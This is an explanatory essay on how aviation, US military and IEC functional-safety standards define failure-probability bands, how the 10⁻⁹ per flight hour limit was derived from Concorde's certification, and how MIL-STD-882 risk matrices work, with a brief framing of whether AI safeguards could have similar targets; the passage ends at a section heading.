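# Probability bands in aviation, military and functional safety standards, and whether AI safeguards could have similar targets

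## What a probability band states and in what units

A probability band is a range of likelihoods that engineers treat as one category when they judge whether a machine is safe enough. The edges of a band usually fall on powers of ten, such as one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Committees that write safety standards match the bands to grades of harm, so that a fault that could kill passengers must be far rarer than one that only annoys them. The best-known limit is 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour, which applies to failures that could bring down an airliner.

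Three standards matter most for what follows. Civil aviation has a rule for large aeroplanes, numbered 25.1309 in the US code. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) guidance on complying with it, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the numbers. The US military has MIL-STD-882, which covers defence equipment of every kind. Its current version is revision E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), as amended in *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Industry has the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC's) IEC 61508, which covers the electrical and computer-based systems that keep plants and machines safe. Its second edition (2010) replaced the original, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998).

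### Severity, likelihood and powers of ten

Likelihood alone is a poor guide to what needs fixing. A reading light that fails once a year on every aircraft is a nuisance, but a rudder that failed as often would make flying unacceptably dangerous. The Department of Defense and IEC therefore both define risk as a combination of an outcome's severity and probability.

Aviation analysts grade failure conditions, which are states of the whole aircraft caused by one or more failures, and class them by the severity of their effects. In a car, "the driver cannot stop" would be a failure condition, and a leaking brake pipe is one of several different failures that can cause it. The FAA grades failure conditions as follows. The last column is calculated for an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all.

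| Severity | Typical effect | Band allowed | Average probability per flight hour | Events in the fleet's life at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less, above 10⁻⁵ | 90,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less, above 10⁻⁷ | 900 |
| Hazardous | Crew may not cope; a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less, above 10⁻⁹ | 9 |
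| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | 0.09 |

The FAA also defines each band in words, and for a fleet of this size the words and numbers agree fairly well. The FAA does not expect a remote failure condition to occur on every aircraft, and 900 events among 1,000 aircraft average just under one each. An extremely remote condition may occur "a few times" in the life of all aircraft of the type, and an extremely improbable one should not occur at all.

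Bands use powers of ten rather than percentages partly for convenience and partly because estimates are imprecise. Assessors who face hundreds or thousands of risks often round each likelihood to the nearest order of magnitude so that they can compare them, according to a former ExxonMobil engineer giving his own views in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nobody can tell two in a billion from three in a billion by analysis, and the FAA does not require analysts to. It accepts a result within a factor of two of the limit for remote failure conditions, within a factor of three for the two rarer bands, and sometimes more, case by case. A band can also span more than one power of ten. Aviation's bands span two, and "remote" in the Department of Defense's example levels spans three, from one in 1,000 to one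 in a million.

### The denominator

The Department of Defense generally takes "improbable" to mean less than one in a million, but it lets each programme choose the denominator: the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service. For an aircraft that will fly 90,000 hours before it retires, a one-in-a-million chance of a mishap over its whole life is about 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour, while a one-in-a-million chance per flight hour gives it a roughly 9 per cent chance of a mishap before retirement. The two hourly rates differ by a factor of 90,000, which is presumably why the department requires every programme to document its numerical definitions.

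The denominator is the exposure, meaning the hours, flights, demands or queries over which a failure could have occurred. Two equally careful drivers have the same accident rate per kilometre, but one who drives 30,000 kilometres a year should expect ten times as many accidents a year as one who drives 3,000.

For equipment that works continuously, the natural unit is failures per hour. A refrigerator compressor with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour fails, on average, once in 100,000 hours of running, or a little over 11 years. If the rate λ stays constant, the expected number of failures in T hours is λT, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λT), which is close to λT when λT is small.

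A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives very different intervals between failures depending on how many aircraft and failure conditions are counted. One machine running continuously at this rate fails about once in 114,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours a year and so sees one event in about 333 years. The limit also applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. If an aircraft type has 100 of them, all exactly at the limit, the fleet sees a catastrophic event about every 3.3 years. (Civil aviation reached 10⁻⁹ by dividing a target for the whole aircraft among individual failure conditions.) A real design should do better than 3.3 years, because many of its failure conditions will be well below the limit. The 114,000-year figure doesn't measure how safe flying is, because it covers only one aircraft and one failure condition.

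Comparisons between industries go wrong in the same way when they mix units. The engineer writing for MIRI puts the highest single risk that well-run US oil and gas companies routinely accept at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, with a failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, has a yearly risk of 3 in a million from that condition. The oil and gas risk is therefore about 33 times higher, though comparing 1 in 10,000 directly with one in a billion would make it look 100,000 times higher. One reason for the gap is that the aviation failure could kill a planeload of people, while the oil and gas figure is for one worker's death.

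A failure probability per flight hour can depend on how long the flights are. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of times a failure condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. In practice, the analyst divides the probability of the failure on a typical flight by that flight's length. Suppose a fault can do harm only at landing, with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. On four-hour flights, the average is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the design meets the guideline. On one-hour flights, the same equipment with the same risk per landing averages 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, outside even the factor of three.

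### Functions that wait for a demand

Probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. It suits safety equipment that is idle most of the time, such as a spare tyre. The measure can also apply to people. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, if a safety function depends on an operator responding correctly, assessors of a well-designed system typically assume that the operator will fail one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure might fall to one in 100, but no lower.

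A probability of failure per demand must be multiplied by the number of demands to show how often the public is exposed to a failure. A shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail in an emergency about once in 10,000 years if it is needed once in ten years, but about once in 100 days if it is needed ten times a day.

IEC handles this by using two scales. The four bands in IEC 61508, called safety integrity levels, are given both in failures per demand and in failures per hour. IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's definitions, put the boundary between the scales at one demand a year. Engineers measure failures per demand if a system faces fewer demands than that and is tested often enough, and failures per hour if it faces more. The lowest figures IEC allows anyone to claim for a single system are 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a system that faces one demand a year,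 these are nearly equal, because 10⁻⁹ per hour over the 8,766 hours in a year is about 10⁻⁵.

Failures of waiting equipment also tend to stay hidden, so the chance that it fails when needed depends on how often it is checked. Suppose spare tyres go flat, unnoticed, once in 20 years on average. A driver who checks every year will find the spare useless in about one puncture out of 40, while a driver who checks an identical tyre every five years will find it useless in about one out of nine. The FAA has a design rule based on this for hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome and that the designer cannot practically eliminate. One method it accepts is to limit how long the failure can go unnoticed, so that this time multiplied by the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

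### Random and systematic failure

All the arithmetic so far assumes that a rate exists. This is uncontroversial for random failures, which come from wear or chance physical causes, as when a light bulb burns out. Nobody can predict when a given bulb will fail, but anyone with a few thousand bulbs can measure how many fail per thousand hours. The IEC described equipment made of many such parts as failing "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (ie random) times".

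A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or software, and recurs whenever its trigger recurs. For example, if a phone model's alarm mishandles the change to summer time, the alarm fails on every phone of that model on the same Sunday. Replacing a phone with another of the same model does not help, because the fault is fixed only by changing the design. IEC concluded in 1997 that engineers cannot accurately quantify such failures because they cannot easily predict the events that trigger them.

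Some engineers also conclude that statistics has no place in judging software. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the mathematics behind the standard, rejects that conclusion. Software that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but the inputs may arrive at random. The failures then occur at random too, and the chapter treats that process as a proper subject for statistics. I think this reply is sound, but the resulting rate describes the software together with its pattern of use. A light bulb's failure rate is fairly easy to separate from how the bulb is used, since living rooms are much alike. But if the inputs to a program change, its earlier failure rate may be worthless even though the code has not changed.

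### Budget, prediction and observed rate

Suppose a document gives a figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour for some failure condition. It could be any of three things.

A probability band could be a design budget, the highest probability the designers may allow. The IEC called this a "target failure measure" and defined it as an intended probability. A budget is based on the severity of the harm and is set before anyone builds the system.

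The probability could be a prediction from analysis. Engineers work out which combinations of part failures would produce the failure condition, then calculate its probability from the parts' failure rates. The result depends on what they agree to count. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to quantify errors by pilots or mechanics, and the analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload tolerable. An assessor who followed HSE's rule of thumb would instead enter a one-in-ten chance that the crew fails to respond correctly. The FAA regards the numbers as aids to engineering judgment and holds that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure condition is extremely improbable.

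It could also be a rate observed in service, which is the number of events divided by exposure. Suppose the budget for one failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the analysis predicts 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. After ten years, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft has flown 30 million hours and had one event, an observed rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. At the budgeted rate, the chance of even one event in that time was 3 per cent, so either the operators were unlucky or the analysts missed something. If there had been no events, the observed rate would be zero, which is not a credible estimate of the true rate. The clean record would also be weak evidence that the design met the budget, because a design with ten times the budgeted rate would have had a 74 per cent chance of the same record.

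The terminology makes these three easy to confuse. The Department of Defense defines frequency as the "actual or expected" number of mishaps over an exposure, so the same word covers both the record and the forecast. IEC's 1997 draft used the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which the 2010 edition changed to an average frequency. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* finds the change odd, because a frequency belongs to events that have happened, and the systems in question generally operate for far less than the hundreds of millions of hours needed to observe one. Much of the history of these numbers involves people reading a budget as an achievement, or a prediction as a track record.

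### AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting serious harm. For example, developers may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The question is whether such a measure could have a target like those above, say one failure in 10,000 dangerous requests, and whether anyone could check that it met the target.

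## How civil aviation arrived at one in a billion per flight hour, 1960s to 1988

Early airworthiness rules specified how to build particular parts and gave no failure rates. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes an old code that required guards on chain-drive sprockets so that the chain could not jam. An inspector can check such a rule quickly, but it doesn't help a designer who has a better alternative to a chain. The approach suited aircraft before the 1950s because their systems were fairly simple and self-contained, so one could usually fail without disabling another. The electrical system was the exception, because several others ran on it.

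US regulators judged systems by a "single fault" criterion, which meant roughly that no one fault should endanger the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) calls the name a misnomer, because engineers also had to consider hidden faults and the further faults that a failure might cause. US rules referred to probability before they put numbers on it. Vincent quotes one saying that no "probable malfunction" should disable a system needed for controlled flight or a safe landing.

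Automatic landing made it hard for regulators to avoid numerical safety targets. The systems that appeared in the early 1960s had many more connections and dependencies than earlier equipment, and nobody could tell at a glance that they were safe. Regulators began to state the level of safety they expected and left designers to show by analysis and tests that their systems reached it. However, Mayes (1968) reported in *Autolanding and Safety* that the British requirements for blind landing still existed only as technical notes and working drafts. Mayes, who worked for Smiths Industries, attributed this to the certifying body's reluctance to devise arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

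### Concorde and the hundred failure conditions

The figure of 10⁻⁹ grew out of the certification of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. The FAA tells the story in an appendix to its current guidance. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They estimated roughly that 10 per cent of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. They therefore reasoned that such hazards on Concorde should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. (The FAA credits this work to the British Civil Aviation Authority, though Mayes names the Air Registration Board as the body that manufacturers had to satisfy in 1968.)

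The limit of 10⁻⁷ applied to all of Concorde's catastrophic failure conditions added together. The regulators sorted hazards into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and gave each of the first three classes a numerical probability. They gave no number to an individual catastrophic condition, because they held that no single failure, however improbable, should foreseeably be able to cause one. With a numerical limit, a manufacturer might have argued that a part whose breakage would destroy the aircraft was acceptable because it rarely broke. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, gives the break-ups of the Comet airliner as an example of earlier disasters that followed from a single failure, and describes a large and successful post-war effort to prevent such failures.

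A limit on the total is awkward to apply. Suppose the hydraulics engineers calculate that the probabilities of their system's catastrophic failure conditions add up to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. They cannot tell whether this is acceptable until the engineers for every other system have finished the same calculation, and a late change to the autopilot could still push the total over the limit. During Concorde's certification, the regulators found analysing every hazard for this purpose onerous and somewhat impractical.

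When they carried Concorde's rules over into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, they solved the problem by assuming that an aircraft's systems could produce no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. They divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave each condition a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The hydraulics engineers could now check their own conditions one at a time, without waiting for anyone else. The rules still prohibited any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, even if that failure met the new limit.

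### How far the answer depends on its assumptions

The calculation is short enough to write in one line:

limit per condition = accident rate × share caused by systems ÷ number of catastrophic conditions

The regulators' inputs were 10⁻⁶, 0.1 and 100. The table below shows how other inputs change the result. The first row is the British derivation, and the second uses a starting rate from Vincent. The remaining values are illustrative.

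| Accidents per million hours | Share caused by systems | Catastrophic conditions | Limit for each, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 10% | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 30% | 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 30% | 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 2,400, although none of the inputs is absurd.

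The accounts disagree on the accident rate, even though it is the easiest input to look up. Vincent starts with roughly four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s, from all causes. Attributing a tenth of these to aircraft systems gives four per 10 million hours. He says regulators then chose a target of one per 10 million because a new objective ought to improve on the record. The FAA gives the same 10⁻⁷ target, but its version lets new aircraft have system-caused accidents about as often as existing ones did, while Vincent's allows only a quarter of that rate. The two starting rates may count different events, since the FAA specifies severe accidents and Vincent does not. Still, both accounts reach the same target from rates that differ fourfold, which suggests that regulators took little more than its order of magnitude from the accident records.

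The 10 per cent share involves more judgment. Most accidents have several causes, as Ladkin points out, and an investigator has to decide which to count. If an instrument fails and the pilots then mishandle the aircraft, the investigator could classify the crash as a system accident or a crew accident. A share of 5 or 20 per cent would have been about as easy to defend, and would have halved or doubled the limit.

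The count of 100 matters most because it is the least constrained. Nobody can look it up, and it depends partly on how an analyst describes the aircraft. If one analyst lists "the cockpit displays go blank or show false readings" as a single failure condition and another lists it as two, the second analyst has two allowances of 10⁻⁹ for the same equipment, which doubles the permitted risk without any change to the design. Vincent assumes 100 conditions in a typical large aircraft, but also writes that only a few conditions at the level of the whole aircraft can lead to catastrophe. A count of ten would have made the limit 10⁻⁸. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in the message that Ladkin was answering, recalled the number as perhaps ten and wasn't sure that anyone had ever written it down.

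A wrong count of catastrophic conditions does not necessarily make an aircraft more dangerous than regulators intended. An aircraft with 300 such conditions may still have a total probability below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour if most of them are a hundred times rarer than the limit. If it has 50, all exactly at the limit, the total is half of what the regulators meant to allow. Dividing the total equally among conditions is a convenience, and it works best when designers keep most conditions well below the limit.

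### The American circulars of 1982 and 1988

In 1970 the FAA, the American regulator, revised its rule on aircraft systems to cover combinations of faults. The revised rule used probability terms, but the FAA only began to attach figures to them in 1982, in its first advisory circular on the rule. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply, and manufacturers may propose others. The FAA's engineers had found that aircraft were becoming too complicated for them to judge the effects of some failures from conventional analysis, tests and past experience. The FAA later said its main aim was to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making a catastrophic accident more likely.

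The FAA took most of its probabilities from the British requirements, but in 1982 it classed functions, rather than failure conditions, as non-essential, essential or critical. A function was critical if its failure could prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Loss of a critical function had to be extremely improbable, on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, and loss of an essential function had to be improbable, on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less. The FAA described these ranges as goals and treated them as overlapping, because probability estimates are inexact.

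Classing functions has a drawback, because one function can fail in more than one way. An engine-performance display might be non-essential because a crew could fly safely without it, but if it showed a wrong figure without warning, the crew might act on it. The FAA recognised this problem and advised that some such displays might need the same analysis as an essential function. By 1988 it had switched to classing failure conditions instead of functions, so a blank display and a misleading one could fall into different classes.

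In 1982 the FAA wanted probability calculations mainly for critical systems that differed significantly from existing ones in their technology, complexity or connections with the rest of the aircraft. It accepted that an analyst might not need a calculation for a duplicated mechanical control cable system, or for powered flight controls with three or four hydraulic systems, if the design resembled those already in satisfactory service. Its rule of thumb, which required no calculation, was that the simultaneous failure of two reliable, independent systems, each with its own backup, would generally be extremely improbable.

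The FAA did not always measure risk per flight hour. For most functions it used an hour of a flight of average length, but for a function used only at a particular moment, such as landing, it asked in 1982 for the risk per landing. The length of the flight therefore did not affect whether such a fault was within the limit, whereas under today's normal method a longer flight can bring it within the limit.

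The FAA's second circular, issued in June 1988, defined three classes of failure condition: minor, major and catastrophic. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, agreed nearly identical guidance with the FAA but kept the British "hazardous" class between major and catastrophic. The FAA put those conditions at the upper end of "major" and called them "severe major" in a flowchart. It added the hazardous class only when it revised the rule in August 2024. The table below lists the present classes, with the American classes of the 1980s in the last column.

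| Class today | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the flight crew | Effect on passengers and others | Allowed range, per flight hour | US class in 1982 / 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or operation | No extra work | Inconvenience | No limit | Non-essential / minor |
| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or fewer functions | Slightly more work | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ or less, above 10⁻⁵ | Non-essential / minor |
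| Major | Significantly smaller margins or fewer functions | Discomfort or much more work | Distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less, above 10⁻⁷ | Essential / major |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins or functions | Too distressed or busy to do their tasks reliably | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less, above 10⁻⁹ | Essential / severe major |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Death or incapacitation | Two or more deaths | 10⁻⁹ or less | Critical / catastrophic |

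All the figures are "on the order of" the value given, and a calculated probability below a range is also acceptable. The FAA does not ask manufacturers to prove the figure for minor conditions, because it regards ordinary industry practice as good enough.

Because the American scheme lacked this class, a major failure condition in 1988 could have any probability from about 10⁻⁵ down to about 10⁻⁹. A fault that made the crew a little less efficient and a fault that left them unable to fly the aircraft reliably were both "major", and no published figure separated them. The FAA said that the more severe conditions should be less probable, and told manufacturers to agree a figure for each with the certifying office early on. The agreed figure mattered, since a condition at 10⁻⁵ would occur a hundred times as often as one at 10⁻⁷.

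The derivation from Concorde's accident budget explains only the bottom row of the table. Vincent writes that regulators had set an objective for the worst outcome and knew that some failures have no consequences, so they then had to define several classes in between. The intermediate figures follow the principle that more harmful failures should be rarer, but steps of one or three powers of ten would have satisfied that principle equally well.

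In its 1988 circular, the FAA wrote "on the order of" before every probability figure because data on component failures are imprecise. For the same reason, it drew the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risks as a thick band on the circular's graph of probability against severity.

Both circulars left software out of the probability calculation. In 1982 the FAA knew of no valid way to assign a probability to errors in specification or design, and it was particularly worried about errors in computer programs. It referred manufacturers to DO-178, a set of recommended development methods from the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics. By 1988 it had concluded that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors remaining in a finished system. It also told assessors to disregard the complexity of the software when deciding whether a system was complex, because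 software was controlled by other means. A calculation could therefore show that a system met the 10⁻⁹ figure without accounting for software errors that might cause it to fail.

### The argument from the life of a fleet

There is another common explanation of the number, which starts from the size of a fleet instead of the accident rate. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, takes an aircraft type with 100 members, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. He then supposes that analysts find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, or 100 in all. If the fleet is to get through its life without any of them, he argues, the budget for each is about 10⁻⁹ per hour:

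1 ÷ (10⁷ hours × 100 conditions) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This fits the FAA's qualitative definition of an extremely improbable failure condition. But a hundred conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, would cause one catastrophic event on average over 10⁷ hours. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of none, each condition would have to be about ten times rarer.

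Rushby cites page 37 of *Systematic Safety*, a book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye that the Civil Aviation Authority published in 1982. Ladkin quotes the passage, and its reasoning runs in the opposite direction. Lloyd and Tye start with the requirement of 10⁻⁹, multiply it by 100 catastrophic effects to get a total of 10⁻⁷, and work out what that means for 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. They get one event in "30 odd years", which they consider "close to the concept of 'virtually never'". They were checking that the requirement gave a tolerable result. Rushby turned this check into a derivation, which explains well what the figure means but is probably not how anyone arrived at it.

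The check also cannot test the count of 100, because Lloyd and Tye use the same count as the Concorde derivation and it cancels out. The check shows only that 10⁻⁷ per hour is about one event in the life of a fleet of 100 aircraft.

A fleet of 100 was a modest assumption for a successful airliner, and it looks small now. Ladkin puts the number of Boeing 787s in service at 1,115, and a thousand aircraft reach 10⁸ hours in about 33 years. If the fleet flies 10⁸ hours instead of 10⁷, the same 100 conditions at the same limit give ten expected events, and the chance of none falls to about one in 22,000. Regulators would have to tighten the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ to get back to one expected event.

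Ladkin also reports that Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 737s, not all of which are still flying. A fleet of 10,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have three catastrophic system failures a year if all 100 conditions were at the limit. Over 30 years the fleet would fly 900 million hours, and a single condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected to occur 0.9 times. The FAA would class that condition as extremely improbable based on its rate, but an engineer applying the words "not anticipated to occur" might well disagree.

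How well the limit protects also depends on how manufacturers divide their aircraft into types. The FAA's stated objective is that an extremely improbable condition should not occur on any large airliner. But it approves one type at a time, so in practice it asks each applicant to consider only the aircraft covered by its own application. Two types with 1,000 aircraft each get the same limit per hour as one type with 2,000, although the two smaller fleets together have the same expected number of events as the large one.

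### An allotment rather than a measurement

None of this shows that 10⁻⁹ was a bad choice. The regulators needed a figure that separate groups of engineers could use on separate systems, years before anyone had flown the aircraft. Dividing a rough total equally among 100 catastrophic conditions gave them one. They never claimed to have counted the conditions, so the choice doesn't depend on 100 being the true number.

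The order of magnitude is also better justified than the derivation suggests. On the British assumptions, other causes produced 0.9 accidents per million hours and systems were allowed 0.1. A limit ten times lower, 10⁻¹⁰, would have reduced the total only from 1.0 to 0.91, possibly at great expense. With a limit ten times higher, 10⁻⁸, the total could have risen to 1.9. So 10⁻⁹ is roughly the point beyond which more reliable systems would have done little for overall safety. A limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would have allowed a total of 1.2, which would have been hard to distinguish from 1.0 in the accident records.

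The FAA has kept the values derived for Concorde mainly because it judges the safety achieved in service to be still acceptable, though it does not treat the values as accident-rate goals. This is a reasonable defence of the whole method, which includes the ban on catastrophic single failures, engineers' judgment and the separate controls on software. It is a much weaker defence of the number itself, because aircraft designed to 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the same ban and scrutiny might have had an equally good record.

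The argument from other causes weakens as flying becomes safer. If other causes produced only 0.09 accidents per million flight hours, a tenth of what the British regulators assumed, system failures at their permitted limit would account for more than half of all accidents. If regulators repeated the Concorde calculation with this lower total accident rate, still allowing systems a tenth of it and assuming 100 catastrophic conditions, the limit for each condition would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.

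## The probability levels of MIL-STD-882, 1969 to the present

Civil aviation regulators could derive a limit because they were dealing with one type of machine and one type of disaster. The US military wanted a single scheme for missiles, trucks, radars and ammunition, and the Department of Defense has not set one limit for all of them. Its engineers rate hazards (conditions that could lead to an accident) by likelihood and severity of harm. These two ratings determine how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

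The US Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882 in July 1969 and made a safety programme mandatory for everything it bought. Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, draws on a history by Clifton Ericson and dates the first categories of likelihood to revision A of June 1977. The department had long graded hazards by severity, but in 1977 it made the acceptance of risk central to its safety programmes, so it also needed to know how often an accident might happen. Revision B (1984) covered software in some detail for the first time.

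### Words, then numbers, then an appendix

The main text of revision C, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), defines the five levels of likelihood only in words. The department explained that engineers generally cannot estimate a hazard's probability numerically early in a design, but can judge it from the safety records of similar systems. Revision D, the department's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), had a number beside each description. For revision E, the working group moved the numbers from the main table to an appendix as an example, according to Walker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*. The table below gives revision E's levels, slightly reworded.

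| Level | For one item | For a fleet or inventory | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | Occurs continuously | 10⁻¹ or more |
| B, Probable | Will occur several times in its life | Will occur frequently | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| C, Occasional | Likely to occur sometime in its life | Will occur several times | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| D, Remote | Unlikely, but possible, in its life | Unlikely, but one can reasonably expect it | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
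| E, Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may not happen | Unlikely, but possible | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| F, Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

In revision D these probabilities applied to the life of one item. A Remote accident therefore had a chance of between one in a million and one in 1,000 of happening during the life of a given truck or aircraft. Revision E has the same numbers but does not fix the exposure they apply to, and its mandatory part gives only the figure for Improbable.

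Walker does not say why the numbers moved, but his account suggests two reasons. In January 2011 the Pentagon's systems engineering office insisted on a generic standard that fire protection and environmental engineers could use as well as safety specialists, and the hazards in these fields have no natural unit in common. Reviewers of the 2011 draft were also concerned about the probability levels and their orders of magnitude. Smith reported in 2008 that an earlier draft would instead have added a finite period of time, or a number of cycles, to the description of each level.

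The numbers in revision D also contradicted the words beside them. A Probable accident "will occur several times in the life of an item", yet its probability in that life was between 1 and 10 per cent. A fault with a one-in-20 chance of destroying a given aircraft during its service would therefore be Probable by the numbers but Remote by the descriptions, since only "unlikely but possible" fits. The department would rate that fault as a High risk if it were classed as Probable and a Serious risk if it were classed as Remote.

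The words for a fleet fit the numbers much better. Among 1,000 aircraft, an Occasional accident with a probability of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per life would happen between one and ten times, which is a fair reading of "several". The words for one item would fit if the probabilities applied to about a hundredth of its life, because a Probable accident would then happen between one and ten times in the whole life. Revision E lets a programme apply the probabilities this way, so a careful programme can make its words and numbers agree, but it has to work out the right exposure itself.

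Revision E's new level, Eliminated (level F), is for hazards that designers have removed. If a missile no longer contains a toxic propellant, for example, the hazard of a toxic leak moves to level F and stays on record. The Department of Defense does not accept training, warnings or protective equipment as ways to reach this level, because a technician can still take off a protective mask. Level F is therefore the only level that describes a design and requires no probability estimate.

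### From a lifetime to an hour

For a military airframe with a life of 8,000 flight hours, a probability of one in a million over that life is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 8,000, or 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is eight times stricter than the civil limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure condition. If one in a million is instead treated as a rate per flight hour, the limit is 1,000 times looser than the civil one.

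The Remote level is wide enough to include both a hazard with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁴ per airframe life and one with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, though the first is 450 times as likely. In a fleet of 500 such airframes, the first has about a 36 per cent chance of destroying at least one aircraft, and the second has about one chance in 1,000. Converted to hourly rates, the probabilities are about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the second hazard would meet the civil limit and the first would exceed it by a factor of more than 100.

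### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a risk level in each cell. The department uses four categories of severity. Catastrophic accidents could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental harm or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical accidents could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cause a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal accidents could cause someone to miss a day or more of work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and Negligible accidents do less harm than that. Revision E replaced revision D's irregular monetary boundaries ($1 million, $200,000 and $10,000) with powers of ten.

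| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Revision E keeps the risk levels from revision D's example matrix but makes the matrix mandatory unless a programme gets formal approval for its own version, derived from the standard tables. A hazard that could kill someone is never rated Low. Even at a probability of one in a trillion, it stays at Medium until the designers eliminate it. A civil certification engineer meets the numerical requirement by showing that a catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable, but a military programme at the same probability still needs someone to accept the risk.

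The choice of column involves judgment too. Engineers graded a hazard by the worst credible accident it could cause in revision C, but by the "most reasonable credible mishap" in revision D. If a truck's brakes fail, the worst credible result is a death, but an analyst might reasonably expect a dented truck. The new wording could therefore move the failure from Catastrophic to Marginal or even Negligible.

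### Who may accept a risk

The department defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further measures. The matrix alone therefore does not rule out any level of risk, and a weapon with a High risk can enter service if a sufficiently senior official accepts that risk.

Revision D gave an example of how to assign this authority:

| Risk level | Official who accepts it in revision D's example |
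|---|---|
| High | Component Acquisition Executive, who heads procurement for a service or agency |
| Serious | Program Executive Officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Medium | Program Manager |
| Low | As directed |

Revision E refers to a separate acquisition instruction, DoDI 5000.02, for the list of officials who can accept risks. An official must accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the users, of comparable rank to that official, must also formally agree. This gives some protection to the people who will fly or drive the equipment, because an official under pressure to deliver it on time cannot accept these risks alone.

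Acceptance of a risk can also lapse if accident reports show that the hazard is more likely than the analysts thought, and officials must then accept the revised risk. If the hazard moves from Remote to Occasional, the decision may pass to a more senior official than the one who first accepted it. This makes a poor initial estimate easier to correct than under a limit that regulators check once, before the equipment enters service, although the correction may come only after an accident.

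### Where the matrix puts hazards in the wrong order

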